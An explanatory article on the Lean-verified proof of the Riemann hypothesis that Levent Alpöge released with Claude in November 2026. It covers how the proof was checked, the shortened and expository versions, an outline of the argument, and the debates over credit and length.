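Compact proofs about neural networks work only for small networks so far, but a computer can check a mathematical proof of almost any length. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. He published no paper, only a four-page note and 14 archives of code for the proof assistant Lean. The archives hold 175,187 files, with about 17.4 million lines in total.

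At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 24 years to read all the code. Reports differ on its size. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* gives 239 million bytes, and Olšák (2026), in *Riemannova hypotéza vyřešena*, gives 1.4 gigabytes. The smaller figure is probably the compressed size, because otherwise the lines would average fewer than 14 characters.

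### What the theorem states

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which is finite when s is greater than 1. At s = 2, for example, it is about 1.645. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The original sum breaks down when the real part is 1 or less, but for real parts between 0 and 1 one can use a sum with alternating signs:

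1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + … = (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) × ζ(s)

The alternating sum is the zeta sum minus twice its even terms. The even terms add up to ζ(s)/2ˢ, so the alternating sum equals (1 − 2/2ˢ)ζ(s). The factor 1 − 2/2ˢ is never zero in this range, so the zeta function is zero exactly where the alternating sum is.

The function is also zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2. That is strong evidence, but it leaves infinitely many zeros unchecked. Before November, mathematicians had proved the claim for just over two thirds of the zeros, according to Xu's *Simple Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-Function* (2026).

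The zeros matter because each one adds a wave to the count of primes, with a height that grows roughly like xᵝ, where β is the zero's real part. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error can't exceed (√x × ln x) / (8π) for any x of at least 2,657. At a trillion, that allows an error of about 1.1 million, some 29 times the actual one. The limit is useful because it also applies to numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

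### Matching the formal statement

A Lean file could define "the Riemann hypothesis" as 1 = 1 and prove it without error, so the reader needs to know which statement the 17.4 million lines prove.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library, Mathlib, 16 months before Alpöge released the proof, so he did not have to write one himself. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean counts natural numbers from 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on.

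The condition that s is not 1 doesn't appear in Riemann's version. It is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib has to assign one, as Lean does for x/0. Mathlib's value for ζ(1) is about −0.98, which isn't zero, so the condition doesn't exclude any zeros.

Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich had earlier written the hypothesis in Lean differently, using the alternating sum. The two versions are equivalent because of the factor (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ), so a reader who distrusts one definition can compare it with the other.

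IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement. This match matters more than who wrote the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll could not have adapted their Mathlib definition to make the proof easier for Claude.

The files also prove a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which replace the 1s in the numerators of the zeta sum with certain repeating patterns. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3. An online atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), lists the result for patterns of every length.

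Lean's developers helped issue a joint statement the next day that certified the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia. The evidence for the generalised hypothesis comes from other checks, including the atlas's record that all five main theorems matched their Mathlib versions.

Alpöge wrote on 20 November that he expected to prove the broader Extended Riemann Hypothesis with more time. On 29 November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the company Axiom Math announced a partial extension to Dedekind zeta functions, which do for certain larger number systems what the zeta function does for the whole numbers. That proof uses three theorems from the literature as axioms. An independent check the next day confirmed that the files compile and use only those three axioms. Somebody still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it is supposed to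 express, because Lean will accept the proof even if an axiom is slightly stronger than the published theorem.

### The first day of checks

On the day of the release, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that reviewers might take weeks to confirm the statement and look for gaps or extra assumptions. They took about a day because, as Olšák points out, the official statement had existed for years and people only had to run the proof against it.

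According to the atlas, two independent kernels had accepted the complete proof by 23:51 UTC on 20 November. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that all 175,187 files had compiled and that an outside checker had accepted the result. An audit found that the proof relies on no axioms beyond the three that Lean users normally accept.

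On 21 November the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative published a joint statement. The journalist Jesse Singal quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*. Both organisations have an interest in Lean's reputation, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and several people did.

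Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a proof can be checked with more than one. But Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two kernels in July, and nobody could read the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof to rule out a similar trick.

Olšák writes that people went beyond two kernels and ran several checkers on Alpöge's files, some of which have themselves been formally proved correct. A hidden trick would have to get past all of them. Someone who accepts the theorem still has to trust Lean's logic, the checkers and the computers that ran them, and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal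 for his work on primes, told the New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain".

Not everyone accepted the checks. Singal describes a critic, a self-described graduate student in physics, who announced a possible fatal flaw on the first day and insisted on 23 November that the code "does not prove Riemann". To succeed, a critic would have to show that Mathlib's definition differs from Riemann's or that the checkers accept a false step. According to Root.cz, by the end of November people had raised some points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a serious error.

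### A readable proof with mistakes in it

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI, according to Inc. Russia. The mathematician Brian Conrad had spent several months checking the manuscript and so far thought well of it.

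*Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) reports that within eight hours, several mathematicians had told Vakil about errors they had found with the help of AI models. Vakil then said he could not vouch even for the general strategy. Masullo's manuscript contained mistakes, although experts could read it from the start. Every checker accepted Alpöge's files, which nobody could read.

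### What acceptance still requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis. It will consider an award only once a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept the proof. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that it had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

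Some mathematicians are also cautious in their own papers. Xu's paper cites Alpöge's announcement but still states its results "assuming RH". One result is that at least 71.27% of the nontrivial zeros are simple, meaning that they are not repeated. Xu loses little by keeping the assumption, because the theorem is correct whether or not readers accept Alpöge's proof, and those who do can drop the assumption.

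### Shorter versions and longer explanations

By early December, several other versions of the proof existed. Most details of the shortened code and the long expositions in this table come from Root.cz's report, and the length of the last item comes from MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani*, discussed below.

| Date (2026) | Length | Author | How people checked it | What it explains |
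|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Alpöge (Anthropic) with Claude | Several kernels and a comparison with Mathlib's statement | Every step, but in a form nobody can read through |
| 25 November | 76,000 lines, plus a more readable version of about 300,000 | Luke Sernau and colleagues (Anthropic) with Claude | Independent computer checks | A shorter route to the same five theorems |
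| Late November | 15 steps | Michael Rubinstein (University of Waterloo) | Lean can't check it, so it needs human readers | The main ideas and their order |
| Late November | 1,687 pages | The rh-lean-roadmap project | No complete independent human review | The argument in ordinary mathematical language |
| Late November | 1,155 pages | Bartosz Naskręcki | No complete independent human review | The same, with links to the formal proof |
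| 2 December | 6 pages | Olga Holtz (University of California, Berkeley) | A preprint that needs human review | Why a certain inequality implies the hypothesis |

AI systems did much of the work on the two long expositions, so a reader can't assume that the written argument matches the formal one. Mismatches like those in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper could go unnoticed in more than a thousand pages. The atlas makes it easier to compare the two arguments by dividing the proof into 14 components and linking 107 declarations (Lean's named definitions and theorems) to their places in the code.

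### How the argument goes

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of work by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero 50 times over at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions, because a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats.

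Differentiating a polynomial repeatedly shows how many times over it is zero at a point. Alpöge explains that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's guide describes a central idea of the proof that does a similar job, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size.

Whole numbers provide a simple example of this conflict. If a positive number is divisible by 2²⁰, it must be at least 1,048,576. More generally, if a positive number N is divisible by the mth power of every prime on some list, then m times the sum of those primes' logarithms is at most the logarithm of N. So if N is small and m is large, the list can't contain many primes. The argument gives only an upper limit, since the list could be short or empty.

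The proof uses far more complicated functions called automorphic forms, which have a great deal of symmetry. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another. Claude suggested studying the primes up to X with a chain of about √X lifts, in which each lift takes the place of one repeated zero. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. For the primes up to a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts.

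These lifts, together with other tools from number theory, lead to an upper limit on the waves in the primes. To measure the waves, one adds up the suitably weighted logarithms of the primes up to x and subtracts the expected total. According to the atlas, certain combinations of these differences stay below x to the power 1/2 + 9ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The limit holds throughout intervals from Y to Y³ᐟ², where Y can be arbitrarily large. For example, an interval that starts at 10,000 ends at a million.

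If some zero had real part 0.75, its wave would reach a height of about a billion when x is a trillion, ignoring constant factors. With ε = 0.01, the limit there is x⁰·⁵⁹, or about 12 million, so the wave would exceed it. The wave from a zero with real part 0.55 would stay below this limit, but ε = 0.001 lowers the exponent to 0.509, and the wave would exceed that limit at large enough x. Any real part above 1/2 is ruled out by some small enough ε. An upper limit is enough because a wave that dips far below the average also rises far above it.

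This leaves zeros with real part less than 1/2. Nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. The proof has already ruled out the partner, so the zero at 0.4 can't exist either.

According to the atlas, the difficulty lies in the upper limit, and the steps from there to the hypothesis are well understood. Two kernels have separately checked that a limit of this kind implies the hypothesis. A mathematician can therefore learn the second half of the proof, and be sure it works, without understanding the theta lifts.

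### What Holtz's six pages prove

Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) covers much of the same material as that second half. In her abstract, she credits the proof by Alpöge and Claude, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's exposition, and promises a short derivation of the hypothesis from a one-sided average over primes. She ends the abstract by saying that one arithmetic bound is "not derived here". MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that the whole derivation depends on this inequality, which is proved in the Lean files.

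Holtz uses only "inert" primes, those that remain prime in a chosen larger number system. If we allow numbers such as 2 + i, where i² = −1, then 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). But 3 has no such factors, so it is inert. She also multiplies terms by a pattern of signs chosen so that the wave from a supposed zero off the line doesn't cancel out.

She then evaluates the resulting sum only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). According to MeteoWeb, she gives the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power. At j = 10, for example, the weight is 4,000 and the distance is 4,641. The weighted sum therefore approximates a total over all the numbers in between. If the average stays below T²⁺ᵋ for every positive ε, the hypothesis follows. When j runs up to T, the numbers run up to T⁴, whose square root is T², so the critical exponent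 is again one half.

Samples taken at the fourth powers eventually catch every wave. The wave from the lowest zero completes a cycle only when x grows by about 56%, and near a trillion, consecutive fourth powers are 0.4% apart. Waves from higher zeros have shorter cycles, but the percentage gap between fourth powers keeps shrinking, so it eventually becomes much smaller than any given wave's cycle. Her abstract states the general result, that sampling preserves every relevant trace of a zero to the right of the line.

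A reader who works through the six-page note will understand why the inequality would prove the hypothesis, but not why the inequality is true. MeteoWeb describes the note as a reduction from 17 million lines to six pages, though it also explains what is missing. The comparison is misleading because the note leaves out the part that the atlas identifies as hard. Holtz makes the omission clear in her abstract, but someone who reads only the title could miss it.

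### Cutting 99.6% of the lines

In his note, Alpöge predicted that people would simplify the proof enormously, "likely immediately". Sernau and his colleagues did so in five days. Their version has 76,000 lines, 0.4% of the original. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks of full-time work, so the number of steps is no longer the main obstacle.

But shortening a proof can make it easier or harder to read. Someone may notice that a thousand separate cases follow from one idea and replace them with a general argument, which helps the reader. Or they may replace a thousand written steps with a single command that makes the computer find the steps again, which leaves the reader with less information. Both reduce the line count by the same amount. The version that Sernau's team made to be more readable is about four times as long as their shortest one, so some of the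 cuts probably made the proof harder to read.

A person could also read all 76,000 lines and still lack the ideas that connect them, as Tim Krabbé did with the 549 chess moves. Rubinstein's 15 steps may make those ideas easier to grasp, but they can't replace the formal proof as evidence that the theorem is true. A better test of understanding is whether a mathematician can use the method on a new problem or say in advance where it will fail. Axiom Math's extension suggests that a person or an AI system can adapt the method, but it doesn't show that a person understands why it works.

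Maynard said he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. According to BAQ.KZ's *Задача на миллион долларов*, Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release confusing and thought Alpöge should have prepared a clear account first. Alpöge gave others something they could check at once, without waiting for a written account, but he left them to work out the explanation.

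### How Claude and Alpöge found it

The Lean files record a proof but not the search that led to it, so readers depend mainly on Alpöge's note for an account of the search. He writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Freedom Bunker describes a timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled, which starts with a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

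Hindustan Times reports a footnote in which Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He added that the Lean code should settle any doubt. The code can settle doubts about the theorem, but not about who had which idea or whether Claude's timeline is accurate. Like any model's account of its own work, the timeline needs support from the records of the search.

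Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because its shares had begun trading the day before the announcement. Granville linked the timing to the share price, and Alpöge called that explanation false. The result of the kernels' check doesn't depend on Alpöge's motives. Claims about how much Claude contributed are harder to check, and for now they come mostly from an Anthropic employee.

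### The 250,000 pages

Alpöge explained that he had released only Lean code because a written version would be unreadable. In a footnote quoted by Freedom Bunker, he added, "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." Many people first heard how long the proof was from this figure, which no one could check.

That day Hindustan Times described a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November the Czech number theorist Vítězslav Kala said in ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“* that an article written for people would currently be 250,000 pages long. Engadget gave that figure as the length of the complete proof. In December MeteoWeb still described a monstrous document that Alpöge had chosen not to release.

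By then, according to IBTimes Australia, Alpöge had apologised for the 250,000-page figure, which he called a joke. It is unclear whether he ever generated such a document. The footnote was the only source for the figure, whereas anyone can download the Lean files and count the lines. The two long expositions written by people have 1,687 and 1,155 pages, each less than 1% of 250,000, although they may leave out details that a complete translation would include.
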